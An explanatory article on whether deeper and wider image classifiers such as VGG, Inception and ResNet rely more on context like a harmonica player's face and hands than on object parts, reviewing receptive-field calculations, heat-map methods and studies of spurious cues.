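# Do deeper and wider image classifiers rely more on context, such as faces and hands, than on object parts?

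## What counts as context, and what deeper and wider mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and picks one label for it from a fixed list. Through the 2010s most image classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which learn from a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels name the objects but don't show where they are in the photographs. The network can therefore learn to use any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label, whether or not the pattern is part of the object.

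Object parts are nameable pieces of the labelled object, such as the wheel of a car or the beak of a bird. Context is everything in the image outside that object. In a photograph of a person playing a harmonica, the instrument's metal cover and row of holes are object parts. The hands cupping the harmonica, the player's face, and the room behind, perhaps with a microphone stand in it, are all context. These kinds of context differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the object, because rooms vary from photo to photo, while the hands and face touch the instrument and sit in much the same arrangement every time.

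Object and context are hard to separate for a harmonica. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked the faces in ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. They found that face boxes cover on average 29.09% of the box around the harmonica, so a rectangle that hides the player's face also hides some of the instrument.

In an online game called ClickMe, players marked the regions of ImageNet photographs that identify the object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the resulting maps as falling largely on the object rather than its context, with a preference for its front or "face". The same work found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match these human maps less well. This could mean that more accurate networks rely more on context, but a network could also differ from the human maps by relying on a different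 part of a harmonica than people do, without using the face or hands of the person playing it.

Context is often good evidence. *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2018) describes a system that learns to find hands in video partly from where the faces are, without labelled hand positions. Faces help because they are easier to detect than hands, which constantly change shape, and because a face narrows down where the hands can be. Context is similarly useful for recognizing a harmonica, because it is small and the player's fingers cover much of it.

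Context can mislead a classifier. A person eating corn on the cob holds both hands to the mouth, as a harmonica player does, and a harmonica in a shop window has no player. A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not define the object. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the paper on the competition built around ImageNet, groups the harmonica with instruments in which breath moves an enclosed column of air. A face is not part of that definition, even if many harmonica photographs contain one. Snow is a similar cue for dogsleds. *A-FMI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that several methods for highlighting the pixels behind a prediction pick out snow and a person when the label is "dogsled". The paper attributes this to faults in the highlighting methods. The network could also have learned to rely on snow and people,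 and the highlighted pixels alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

A hard image is one that many models or people misclassify, though studies use different thresholds. A harmonica in a shop window may be hard because the usual context is missing. A harmonica almost hidden in its player's hands may be hard because little of it is visible, which leaves a classifier with mostly context to use.

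### The networks and their sizes

The ImageNet competition's classification task has 1,000 labels, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs for measuring accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring. The looser measure exists because one photograph can contain several objects and some labels, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, are nearly impossible to tell apart.

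A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image or the previous layer's output and records how strongly each location matches each filter. Each filter produces one map, called a channel. Width is the number of channels in each layer, and depth is the number of layers with learned weights that an image passes through in sequence. Reported depth varies somewhat with what counts as a layer. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) counted 22 layers in their network GoogLeNet, or 27 with the pooling layers, which shrink the maps and have no weights. They put the number of separate building blocks at about 100.

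AlexNet, the earliest network in the comparison, had eight layers and won the competition in 2012, according to Georgia Tech's lecture slides *Deeper Deep Learning*. Three families of networks followed it.

VGG is the simplest example of making a network deeper. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) stacked layers of 3×3 filters, with channels doubling in steps from 64 to 512, and increased the depth from 11 layers to 19. Error fell as they added layers and levelled off at 19.

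GoogLeNet was the first Inception network. An Inception module runs filters of several sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) in parallel with a pooling step and joins their outputs, so one stage responds to patterns at several scales. Additional 1×1 filters, which need little computation, first reduce the number of channels that the larger filters process. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) reworked the design into Inception-v3, partly by replacing large filters with sequences of smaller ones.

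*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that a plain 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one, even on the training images. To fix this, the paper introduced ResNets, which use residual connections to add each block's input x to its output. The block then computes y = F(x) + x and only has to learn the change F(x). With these connections, the 34-layer network had a lower top-1 error than the 18-layer one (25.03% against 27.88%).

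Other researchers then made networks wider instead of deeper. Zagoruyko and Komodakis built a wide 16-layer network that beat a thin one of about a thousand layers on tiny images. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) followed this work in *Wider or Deeper*, building residual networks with few layers and up to 4,096 channels.

| Network | Year | Depth | Parameters (millions) | Published accuracy, top-1 / top-5 (%) | Accuracy in Yang and colleagues, top-1 / top-5 (%) |
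|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 60 | 59.3 / 81.8 | 56.0 / 78.8 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 138 | 75.2 / 92.5 | 71.7 / 90.5 |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 19 | 144 | 75.2 / 92.5 | 72.4 / 90.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 22 | 6.8 | 71.0 / 89.9 | – |
| Inception-v3 | 2015 | 42 | under 25 | 78.8 / 94.4 | – |
| ResNet-18 | 2015 | 18 | 11.7 | 72.1 / – | 69.8 / 89.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 | 25.6 | 76.5 / 93.2 | 75.5 / 92.5 |
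| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 60.2 | 78.2 / 94.2 | 77.9 / 93.9 |
| Wide residual network of Wu and colleagues | 2016 | 20 | roughly 80 | 79.0 / 94.5 | – |

Parameters are the learned weights. The counts for the residual networks are totals calculated from the published layer shapes. Most of the published accuracies come from the networks' designers. However, the AlexNet figures come from Simonyan and Zisserman, GoogLeNet's top-1 figure comes from the Inception-v3 paper, and Wu and colleagues measured ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

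The published column is a poor basis for ranking because the teams tested in different ways. The VGG figures average over several rescaled copies of each photograph, the ResNet-18 figure averages over ten crops, and the Inception figures use one crop. Yang and colleagues trained their networks with a single pipeline and tested each on one central crop. Their results suggest that training and testing procedure can matter as much as architecture. VGG-16's top-1 accuracy was 3.5 points below its published figure, a larger gap than the 3.1 points between VGG-19 and ResNet-50 in the published column.

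A network's depth, width and size, measured in parameters, are different properties. VGG-19 has about 21 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet but three fewer layers. AlexNet and ResNet-152 have almost the same number of parameters, although AlexNet has 8 layers and ResNet-152 has 152. The wide network, with only 20 layers, does slightly better than ResNet-152.

A layer of k×k filters has k² × C_in × C_out weights, where C_in and C_out are the numbers of input and output channels. Doubling the width of a whole network therefore roughly quadruples its parameters, while doubling the number of equal layers only doubles them. Most of VGG-19's size comes from its last three layers, and very little from its depth. Those layers are fully connected, meaning that every input has a separate weight for every output, and the first of them turns 7×7×512 numbers into 4,096, which takes about 103 million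 weights. GoogLeNet averages each of its final 1,024 channels down to a single number before the last layer, which then needs only about a million.

These networks are old, but courses still teach them, and Georgia Tech notes that researchers still use Inception features to score computer-generated images.

### Three claims that can come apart

"Bigger networks lean more on context" bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

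One possible claim is that architectures differ in how much they rely on context, so that VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 would depend on the player's face to different degrees when given the same harmonica photographs. This could be true for reasons unrelated to depth or width, such as the receptive field (the region of the image that can affect a given unit) or the training recipe. Simonyan and Zisserman rescaled each training photograph so that its shorter side measured between 256 and 512 pixels, then cut out a 224-pixel square, which at the larger scales may contain only a small object or part of one. For GoogLeNet, Szegedy and colleagues recommended patches covering 8% to 100% of the image. A network that is often shown a harmonica without its player during training may learn less about players, whatever its architecture.

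Testing whether depth changes the use of context requires networks from one family that differ in little except the number of layers. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are such a pair, but ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are a better one because the gap in depth is much larger and the two have the same channel counts at every stage. However, ResNet-152's extra layers more than double the parameters, so depth and size increase together. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 make a weaker comparison because they also use different kinds of blocks.

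The remaining claim concerns width, or over-parameterisation. A network is over-parameterised when it is larger than necessary to fit every training example without error. GoogLeNet has about five weights per ImageNet training image and VGG-19 has more than a hundred, but those ratios alone do not establish that either network is over-parameterised. The plain 34-layer network of He and colleagues fitted the training set less well than its 18-layer counterpart, even though it had more weights. No two networks in the table differ only in width, so testing this claim requires training the same design at several widths.

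Accuracy complicates all three comparisons, because the deeper members of a family are usually also more accurate. Suppose covering the faces in photographs lowers one network's accuracy from 80% to 70% and a second network's from 90% to 78%. The second network is still more accurate on the covered photographs, but its accuracy drops by 12 points rather than 10. The drop is the relevant measure of reliance on context, because accuracy on the covered photographs alone would favour whichever network was better to begin with.

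### Using a cue and needing it

A classifier uses a cue if changing the cue changes its scores. It needs the cue if removing the cue makes its answer wrong. For example, a network might give "harmonica" a score of 0.90, which falls to 0.60 when the player's face is covered. The network used the face but did not need it, because "harmonica" still ranks first. On a blurrier photograph, covering the face might lower "harmonica" from 0.50 to 0.30 and raise "flute" to 0.40. In that case the network needed the face, because its top answer changed from "harmonica" to "flute".

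Accuracy reflects only changes in the predicted label, and top-5 accuracy misses some of those, since the correct label can fall from first place to fourth without affecting the result. A network can also recognize an image from either of two cues, such as a face or an instrument. Covering only one then changes little, but covering both ruins the prediction. A small drop after covering one cue is therefore weak evidence that the network ignored it.

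Yang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on photographs with blurred faces and tested them on blurred photographs. Top-5 accuracy for harmonica, averaged over the architectures, was 8.93 points lower than for networks trained and tested on the originals. This experiment measures how well a network can do when it never had visible faces to learn from. It doesn't measure how much a network trained on ordinary photographs uses faces, because the retrained network could have learned to use other cues instead. The lower accuracy also doesn't establish that the networks needed context, because the blur covered part of the harmonica too. Testing whether an existing network uses context requires keeping its weights fixed and changing the picture without altering the harmonica.

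## How much of an image each architecture can use

A network can use a harmonica player's face only if pixels from the face reach the units that produce the answer. Each unit in a convolutional layer responds only to a limited square of the photograph, called its receptive field. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) points out that the width of this field limits the size of the patterns the unit can detect. A unit whose field covers only the harmonica cannot respond to how the instrument, hands and face fit together.

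### Calculating the receptive field

A unit in a first layer of 3×3 filters has a field 3 pixels wide. A unit in a second such layer takes input from a 3×3 block of first-layer units. Their fields overlap, so together they cover an area 5 pixels across rather than 9.

Fields grow faster after a layer with a stride above 1, meaning that its filters move more than one position at each step. With a stride of 2, neighbouring units in the layer's output have fields that start twice as far apart, so later filters span twice as much of the image.

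Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the total. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) gives the same rule one layer at a time:

r_l = r_{l−1} + (k_l − 1) × j_{l−1}

Here r_l is the width of the field after layer l, k_l is the width of that layer's filters, and j_{l−1} is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Both r and j start at 1. The first of the k units that a filter covers contributes its whole field, and each of the other k − 1 widens the field by j pixels.

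VGG-16 starts with two convolutional layers and a pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each 2×2 square and has a stride of 2. Its first seven steps work out as follows.

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
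| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

In VGG-16's last block, each 3×3 layer widens the receptive field by 32 pixels, and the field reaches 212 pixels at the final pooling layer. If a harmonica and its player's face together span 150 pixels, the first units that can respond to both are in the twelfth of the network's 13 convolutional layers, where the field is 164 pixels wide.

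Araujo and colleagues calculated receptive fields 212 pixels wide for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50, 1,311 for Inception-v3 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, or 299 for Inception-v3, so only VGG-16's field is narrower than the image. A unit at the centre of VGG-16's final 7×7 map covers about 90% of the image, but a corner unit covers only about 30%, because much of its field falls on the zeros added around the edge. In ResNet-50, even the corner units cover the whole image, so ResNet-152's larger field doesn't give it access to any more context.

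### Central pixels count for more

Pixels within a receptive field don't all influence the output equally. With two layers of 3×3 filters, the central pixel of a row can reach the output unit by three routes, the pixels beside it by two, and the outermost pixels by one. In two dimensions, the central pixel has nine routes and a corner pixel has one.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in simplified networks with many layers, the influence of pixels on a unit's output approaches a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on the middle of the unit's receptive field. They called the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. They measured it by calculating how much a unit's output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and averaging over many runs.

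For n layers of k×k filters with equal weights and a stride of 1, the standard deviation of the bell curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 3×3 filters, going from 20 layers to 80 nearly quadruples the width of the theoretical field, from 41 pixels to 161. The standard deviation, and with it the width of the effective field, only doubles, from 3.7 pixels to 7.3.

The effective field depends on training as well as architecture. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every pixel of street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was only about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. In a second ResNet, trained to classify images 32 pixels wide, the effective field also grew during training but still didn't fill the image, even though the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide.

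Full-sized ImageNet networks don't follow the square-root rule well. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) used bird photographs to measure how much each pixel influenced the central unit of the final map, then fitted bell curves to the results.

| Network | Theoretical field (pixels) | Standard deviation of effective field, x / y (pixels) | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) |
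|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 / 74 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 / 97 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 / 62 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 / 61 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 / 59 | 78.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 427 | 58 / 61 | 78.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 971 | 57 / 60 | 78.8 |

The theoretical figures for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are 56 pixels lower than those of Araujo and colleagues because the two software versions shrink their feature maps at slightly different points. ResNet-34 has a wider receptive field than ResNet-50, despite having fewer layers, because each of its blocks contains two 3×3 filters, while a ResNet-50 block contains only one. The other two filters in a ResNet-50 block are 1×1, so they add depth without widening the field.

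From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the theoretical receptive field more than triples, but the effective receptive field doesn't grow. When the effective field has a standard deviation of 60 pixels, a pixel at the middle of the image's edge has a little under a fifth of the influence of a central pixel. The effective field is smaller than the theoretical one, but it is easily wide enough to include a face next to a harmonica.

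Araujo and colleagues found that networks with larger theoretical receptive fields tended to be more accurate, and suggested that a large field was necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy. The ResNets fit that pattern poorly, since ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-34 even though its theoretical field is less than half as large and its effective field is also smaller. The higher accuracy of deeper ResNets is therefore not good evidence that they take in more context.

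Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, found slightly more growth with depth. Half of the influence on the central unit came from a square covering 3.2% of the picture in ResNet-101 and 3.9% in ResNet-152. These percentages are small partly because the researchers enlarged the photographs to 1,024 pixels. At that size, a square covering 3.9% of the picture is about 200 pixels wide and would cover most of an ordinary input.

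Residual connections may explain why the extra layers enlarge the receptive field so little, since the field does not grow along the route that bypasses a block's filters. Luo and colleagues also found that such connections make effective fields smaller. But depth can enlarge the effective field in other designs. In an audio classifier described in *Over-Parameterization and Generalization in Audio Classification* (2021), four extra blocks of 1×1 filters enlarged it while the theoretical field stayed the same.

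The receptive-field formula includes filter widths and strides but not channel counts. Adding channels gives the network more detectors at each location, all with the same field. The wide networks in the table have twice as many channels inside each block as the ordinary versions but the same theoretical fields. Their effective fields are about the same size or slightly smaller. After Kim and colleagues trained the networks further on a smaller set of photographs, the wide versions had slightly larger effective fields. Receptive-field theory therefore gives no reason to expect wider networks to rely more, or less, on context.

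### How the whole picture reaches the answer

The parallel filters in an Inception module widen the receptive field by different amounts. Early in GoogLeNet, where neighbouring units are 8 pixels apart, a 1×1 filter adds nothing to the field, a 3×3 filter adds 16 pixels and a 5×5 adds 32. The next module receives these outputs together, so one filter can combine a small detail, such as a row of holes, with a larger shape around it. Published totals count only the widest route through a network. In GoogLeNet, the calculated field is 715 pixels for the widest route through its nine modules and 75 for the narrowest. The total does not show which routes carry most of the evidence after training.

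The final map still has to become a single score for each label, and the architectures do this in different ways. The ResNets share GoogLeNet's averaging step, global average pooling. With a 7×7 map, the score for "harmonica" is

score = b + (1/49) × Σ (w · f_p)

where f_p is the list of channel values at position p, w is the list of weights for "harmonica", and b is a constant. Each position therefore adds its own evidence to the total. Suppose ten positions over the face contribute 4 each, five positions over the instrument contribute 8 each, and the rest contribute nothing. The average is 80/49, or about 1.6, and half of it comes from the face. A face can raise the score in this way even if no unit's field contains both the face and the harmonica. BagNets, which classify from small patches, combine their evidence in the same way.

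Averaging discards position, so the last step cannot determine whether the harmonica is at the player's mouth or on a table. Units must detect that arrangement before the averaging, and ResNet-50's receptive fields are wide enough for them to do so. Averaging also favours evidence that covers a large area. A small harmonica fills few positions, so the units that detect it must respond more strongly to contribute as much as those that detect a face filling many.

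VGG's first fully connected layer uses different weights at different positions, so one of its units can respond to a face in the upper part of the image together with a harmonica below it. For example, if each contributes 1 and the unit subtracts 1.5 and sets negative results to zero, its output is 0.5 when both are present and zero when either is missing. In the formula, this layer counts as a 7×7 filter and widens VGG-16's field from 212 to 404 pixels, enough to cover the whole image from the centre. VGG-16 can therefore use context from anywhere in the image, despite its smaller convolutional field.

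### Larger filters and vision transformers

Effective fields grow in proportion to filter width but only with the square root of depth, so Ding and colleagues tried a few very large filters. In RepLKNet, their network with filters up to 31×31, half of the influence on the central unit came from 43.2% of the picture, about eleven times the share in ResNet-152. The larger field helped classification only a little. Enlarging the filters from 3×3 to 13×13 raised ImageNet accuracy from 82.1% to 83.0%, and enlarging them further to 31×31 added less than 0.1 points. Performance at labelling every pixel of a scene improved more, by about three points on that task's standard measure from the smallest filters to the largest.

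Wang and Xi (2025) argue in *UniConvNet* that the shape of the effective field matters more than its size, and that nearby pixels should keep the most influence. One version of their network reached 82.7% on ImageNet with filters of 7×7 to 11×11, but only 81.8% with filters of 27×27 to 31×31. Large fields are also becoming faster to compute. In *WBMM*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an operation covering 14×14 windows that runs faster than a standard version with 5×5 filters.

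Vision transformers have largely replaced the networks of the 2010s in research. They cut a picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. According to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, attention can combine information from across the whole picture even in the lowest layers. The theoretical field therefore covers the full picture almost from the start, however deep the network is.

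The effective field is narrower in transformers too. In *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that the final output for the central patch depended mostly on that patch and only slightly on the others. Larger transformers had wider effective fields than smaller ones, but only after training. The maps in *MFil-Mamba* (2026) show a field that spans the picture for the transformer DeiT-S and a local one for Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. ResNet-50's field in the same comparison is highly local.

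### Possible use and actual use

Receptive fields establish which parts of an image a network could use, but not which parts it does use. Two copies of ResNet-50 have identical theoretical receptive fields even if only one was trained on photographs of harmonicas with players. An effective receptive field is closer to actual use because it depends on the trained weights, but it averages over many images and usually describes one unit. It measures how strongly a location affects that unit, not whether a face at that location raises the score for "harmonica".

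An experiment on trained networks suggests that features located on an object contain information from its surroundings. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) averaged a network's features over each object's area and used the result to search a large collection for objects of the same category. When they replaced everything outside the object with grey, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L kept 66% of its search accuracy, and the transformer ViT-L kept 59%. The transformer, which uses attention across the whole picture, depended somewhat more on context, but the convolutional network depended on it too. Some of the loss may come from the grey itself, which also affected the features, and searching for similar objects is a different task from choosing a label.

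Object size mattered much more than the choice between these two networks. ConvNeXt-L kept 92% of its accuracy for the largest third of objects and 24% for the smallest third. A harmonica in a full-length photograph of its player would be among the small ones.

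## Heat maps and feature detectors in Inception, ResNet and VGG

A heat map marks the pixels that an explanation method credits for a network's prediction, in an attempt to show which parts of a photograph the network used. If the map for "harmonica" is bright over the player's nose and fingers, the network appears to rely on context, but whether that inference is right depends on how the method assigns credit.

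### How to make a heat map

Occlusion maps are the simplest kind of heat map. A researcher covers part of the photograph with a grey square, runs the network, records the score for the label, and repeats this with the square in other positions. The map is hottest where covering the photograph lowers the score most. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) made its maps this way. With a 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time, a 224-pixel photograph needs 25 × 25 = 625 runs. Occlusion measures a real change in the output, but the result depends on the size and colour of the square.

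Grad-CAM needs only one pass forward through the network and one pass back. The forward pass gives the channels of the last convolutional layer, A_k, and a score y for the label. The backward pass gives the gradient, which is how much y would change if each value in A_k rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all Z positions to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

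α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i,j)

map(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(i,j))

Finally, it stretches this small map to the size of the photograph.

In a ResNet or an Inception network, global average pooling makes the gradient the same at every position, so the Grad-CAM map shows how much each position adds to the score, up to scale and with negative values removed. Grad-CAM is less exact for VGG because it averages away the position-specific weights of VGG's fully connected layers. Even in a ResNet, a bright position over the harmonica doesn't prove that the harmonica's own pixels mattered, because the receptive field of the unit there also includes the face.

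Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the label's score and passes it back through the layers until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Each unit divides its share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule with two settings, α and β, where α − β = 1. Inputs that raised the unit's output divide α times its share, and inputs that lowered it divide −β times its share. Suppose a unit has a share of 4, and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. With α = 2 and β = 1, they receive 6, 2 and −4. With α = 1 and β = 0, they receive 3, 1 and 0. Both sets add up to 4, but only the first shows evidence against the label.

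### Comparing relevance inside and outside the box

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, turned LRP maps into a measure of context use:

μ = (mean relevance per pixel outside the object's box) / (mean relevance per pixel inside it)

A μ near 0 means that the average pixel outside the box gets far less credit than the average pixel inside, and a μ of 1 means that they get equal credit. They calculated μ for the 20 labels of PASCAL VOC 2007, a photograph collection with a box around each object. They used CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and trained it further on PASCAL photographs. μ was lowest for labels such as aeroplane, bird, sheep and dog. Samek and colleagues point out that context mattered much more for chairs and sofas.

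The paper compared CaffeNet with Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches and has no deep stack of learned layers. Fisher vectors generally had higher ratios. Their maps for boats mostly marked the water, and their maps for horses marked a copyright tag in the corner of the image. This difference was hard to detect from accuracy, since the two classifiers were about 6 points apart for boats and 1 point apart for horses on PASCAL's standard measure. In one sheep photograph, the Fisher vector map marked the grass as evidence for "sheep" and a person's face as evidence against it, while CaffeNet's map marked neither as evidence for "sheep".

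Bach and colleagues concluded that Fisher vectors use context to compensate for their lack of depth. However, the two classifiers differ in much more than depth, so the result is weak evidence of how an 8-layer network would differ from a 50-layer one. Some of the gap may also come from the heat maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) notes that the Fisher vector maps are less detailed, and a coarse map can assign relevance to pixels on both sides of a box's edge.

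The ratio would be a poor measure for harmonicas because a harmonica's box usually contains fingers and part of a face, which would count as the object. Bach and colleagues mention a similar problem with aeroplanes taking off, whose slanted shape leaves a lot of sky in the box. Averaging per pixel can also hide context that covers a large area. In the earlier 7×7 example, the ten face positions and the five harmonica positions each supplied a total of 40, or half of the evidence. The mean is 8 over the harmonica and 40/44, or 0.91, everywhere else. That makes μ about 0.11, which suggests very little use of context, whereas dividing the totals instead of the means gives 1.

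Samek, Montavon and Müller (2018), in *Tutorial on Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models in Computer Vision*, applied a ratio of this kind to CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN S on ImageNet. Their slides report that context use was "anti-correlated with performance", which would mean that GoogLeNet, the deepest and most accurate of the three, used context least. VGG CNN S comes from the same Oxford group as VGG-16 but has only eight layers, so the comparison doesn't cover the deep VGG networks. The slides give no sample size and credit the result to the 2016 conference version of *Analyzing Classifiers*, but the 2015 version reports experiments only on PASCAL VOC.

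*Time for a Background Check!* (2020) seems to contradict the slides. It tested 32 networks on images with the object masked, and the more accurate networks tended to get more labels right from the background alone. Both results could be correct, because a better network may extract more from the background when the object is hidden, yet rely proportionally more on the object when both are visible.

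### Differences between the networks' maps

In *Analyzing and Validating Neural Networks Predictions*, Binder, Samek and colleagues (2016) noticed that GoogLeNet's LRP maps concentrated on animals' faces more than CaffeNet's did, and gave a few example photographs. Samek and colleagues reported the same pattern in "many animal images", without a count, and suggested that GoogLeNet was better at picking out the relevant information. An animal's face is part of the labelled object, so this is evidence that GoogLeNet relies on a distinctive object part, not that it would rely on context such as a harmonica player's face.

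An earlier paper from the same group, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), found the maps of the same two networks highly similar. Its method is equivalent to LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, except at the first layer. Samek and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 1 for their example maps. The difference between GoogLeNet and CaffeNet may therefore depend partly on these settings, although the two papers also used different photographs.

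Zhang and colleagues' method, A-FMI, modifies Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses gradients, which only capture the effect of a small change, so they can be zero for a feature that matters. In one example Zhang and colleagues give, the output rises from 1 to 2 as a feature rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the feature's value is 2, its gradient is zero and it gets no credit. A-FMI gives it credit because it compares the photograph with a reference picture, normally a black one.

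The paper presents A-FMI maps for VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101, a variant of ResNet. When a photograph showed one animal, the VGG maps tended to mark a distinctive part such as the head, while the ResNet maps covered the whole body. When it showed several objects, the VGG maps marked them separately and the ResNet maps covered them with one large region. These observations come from a single figure of examples, not from the paper's separate test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

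These maps are weak evidence about context, since the head and the body both belong to the animal. A larger region could include a hand or a neighbouring object, but some of the extra size may come from the heat-map method. VGG's last convolutional layer produces a 14×14 map and ResNet's produces a 7×7 one, so each ResNet position covers four times as much of the photograph. The paper describes ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 in the same terms, so there is no sign that depth matters within that family.

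In *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (2018), AlexNet's heat maps included some of the background, while those of VGG-19 and ResNet-18 located the object accurately. The paper suggests that AlexNet did worse because it has fewer layers, larger filters and half as many channels in an early layer. If so, wider and deeper networks rely less on background, but the comparison used only two photographs, and the networks differ in width, depth and filter size all at once.

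*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) looked for pixels whose removal changes the prediction, or which are enough to preserve it. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 needed more such pixels than GoogLeNet and AlexNet did. The number didn't rise consistently with depth, since GoogLeNet has more layers than VGG-16 but needed fewer pixels. VGG-16's maps often marked pixels at the very edge of the picture, which usually shows context. The paper doesn't establish what these pixels contributed to the prediction.

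### VGG-16's mistakes

Li, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond saliency*, argued that VGG-16 makes mistakes because it recognises a single object and uses too little of the context around it. Their "salient relevance" maps keep only the regions of an LRP map that stand out from the rest. In their main example, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a grey wolf running from an ox as "ox", and the map marked only the ox. The paper gives eight more mistakes of this kind, with answers such as "desk" and "mailbox".

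The wolf photograph could equally support the opposite conclusion. Its correct label is "gray wolf", so the ox is context, and relying on it produced the wrong answer. The wolf and the ox also both have ImageNet labels, so VGG-16 may simply have labeled the ox instead. The paper didn't remove the ox, or change anything else in the photographs, to see how the answers would change.

The filtering step is also biased against context. In a photograph of a grand piano that AlexNet classified correctly, LRP marked many pixels outside the piano. The researchers assumed that the relevant pixels should lie on the piano and presented their method as an improvement because it removed the others. If AlexNet had used the room to recognise the piano, the filtering would have removed the evidence of this.

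The paper also shows nine photographs that VGG-16 classified correctly and AlexNet did not. In one, a red bus stands in front of buildings. AlexNet classified the image as "cinema", and its map covered the bus and the buildings, while VGG-16's map covered only the bus. The deeper network appears to separate the object from its surroundings better. But the researchers chose photographs on which AlexNet failed and VGG-16 succeeded, so the sample would tend to favour VGG-16 whatever caused the errors.

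The paper also compared two networks with the same 16-layer architecture, VGG-16 and VGG-Face, which was trained on 2.6 million pictures of faces. In nine photographs that each showed a person and another prominent object, VGG-Face's maps marked the face and VGG-16's marked the object, such as a harp or a microphone. The difference in training was therefore enough to change whether the maps marked a face. VGG-16's training set, ImageNet, has no label for faces, but Yang and colleagues found many faces in its photographs, so Li, Tian and colleagues are wrong to explain the result by saying that VGG-16 had never been exposed to human faces. VGG-16 could have learned to use faces as context, although these nine maps don't show it doing so.

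### Inception-v3 and grass

*Towards interpreting computer vision based on transformation invariant optimization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 by generating pictures that each network would label with high confidence. The researchers started from a black picture, adjusted its pixels to raise the score for one label, rotated the result, and repeated these steps. For "soccer ball", ResNet-50 and VGG-19 produced hexagons like those on the ball's surface. Inception-v3 produced a texture that reminded the researchers of grass, and they suspected the network had learned to associate grass with ball games.

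The networks were then shown three photographs of grass. ImageNet has no label for grass, so every available answer was wrong. Inception-v3 labelled almost all of them as balls, usually golf balls, while ResNet-50 and VGG-19 tended to choose animals that often appear on grass.

In a further test, they covered the ball in three photographs of soccer balls that all three networks had labelled correctly. ResNet-50 had been 100% confident in "soccer ball" for one of these photographs. With the ball covered, its top answer was "fountain", at about 5%, while VGG-19 answered "hare" and Inception-v3 answered "golf ball". Because the networks scale their inputs differently, the cover was black for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 but grey for Inception-v3, so the three networks didn't receive identical pictures.

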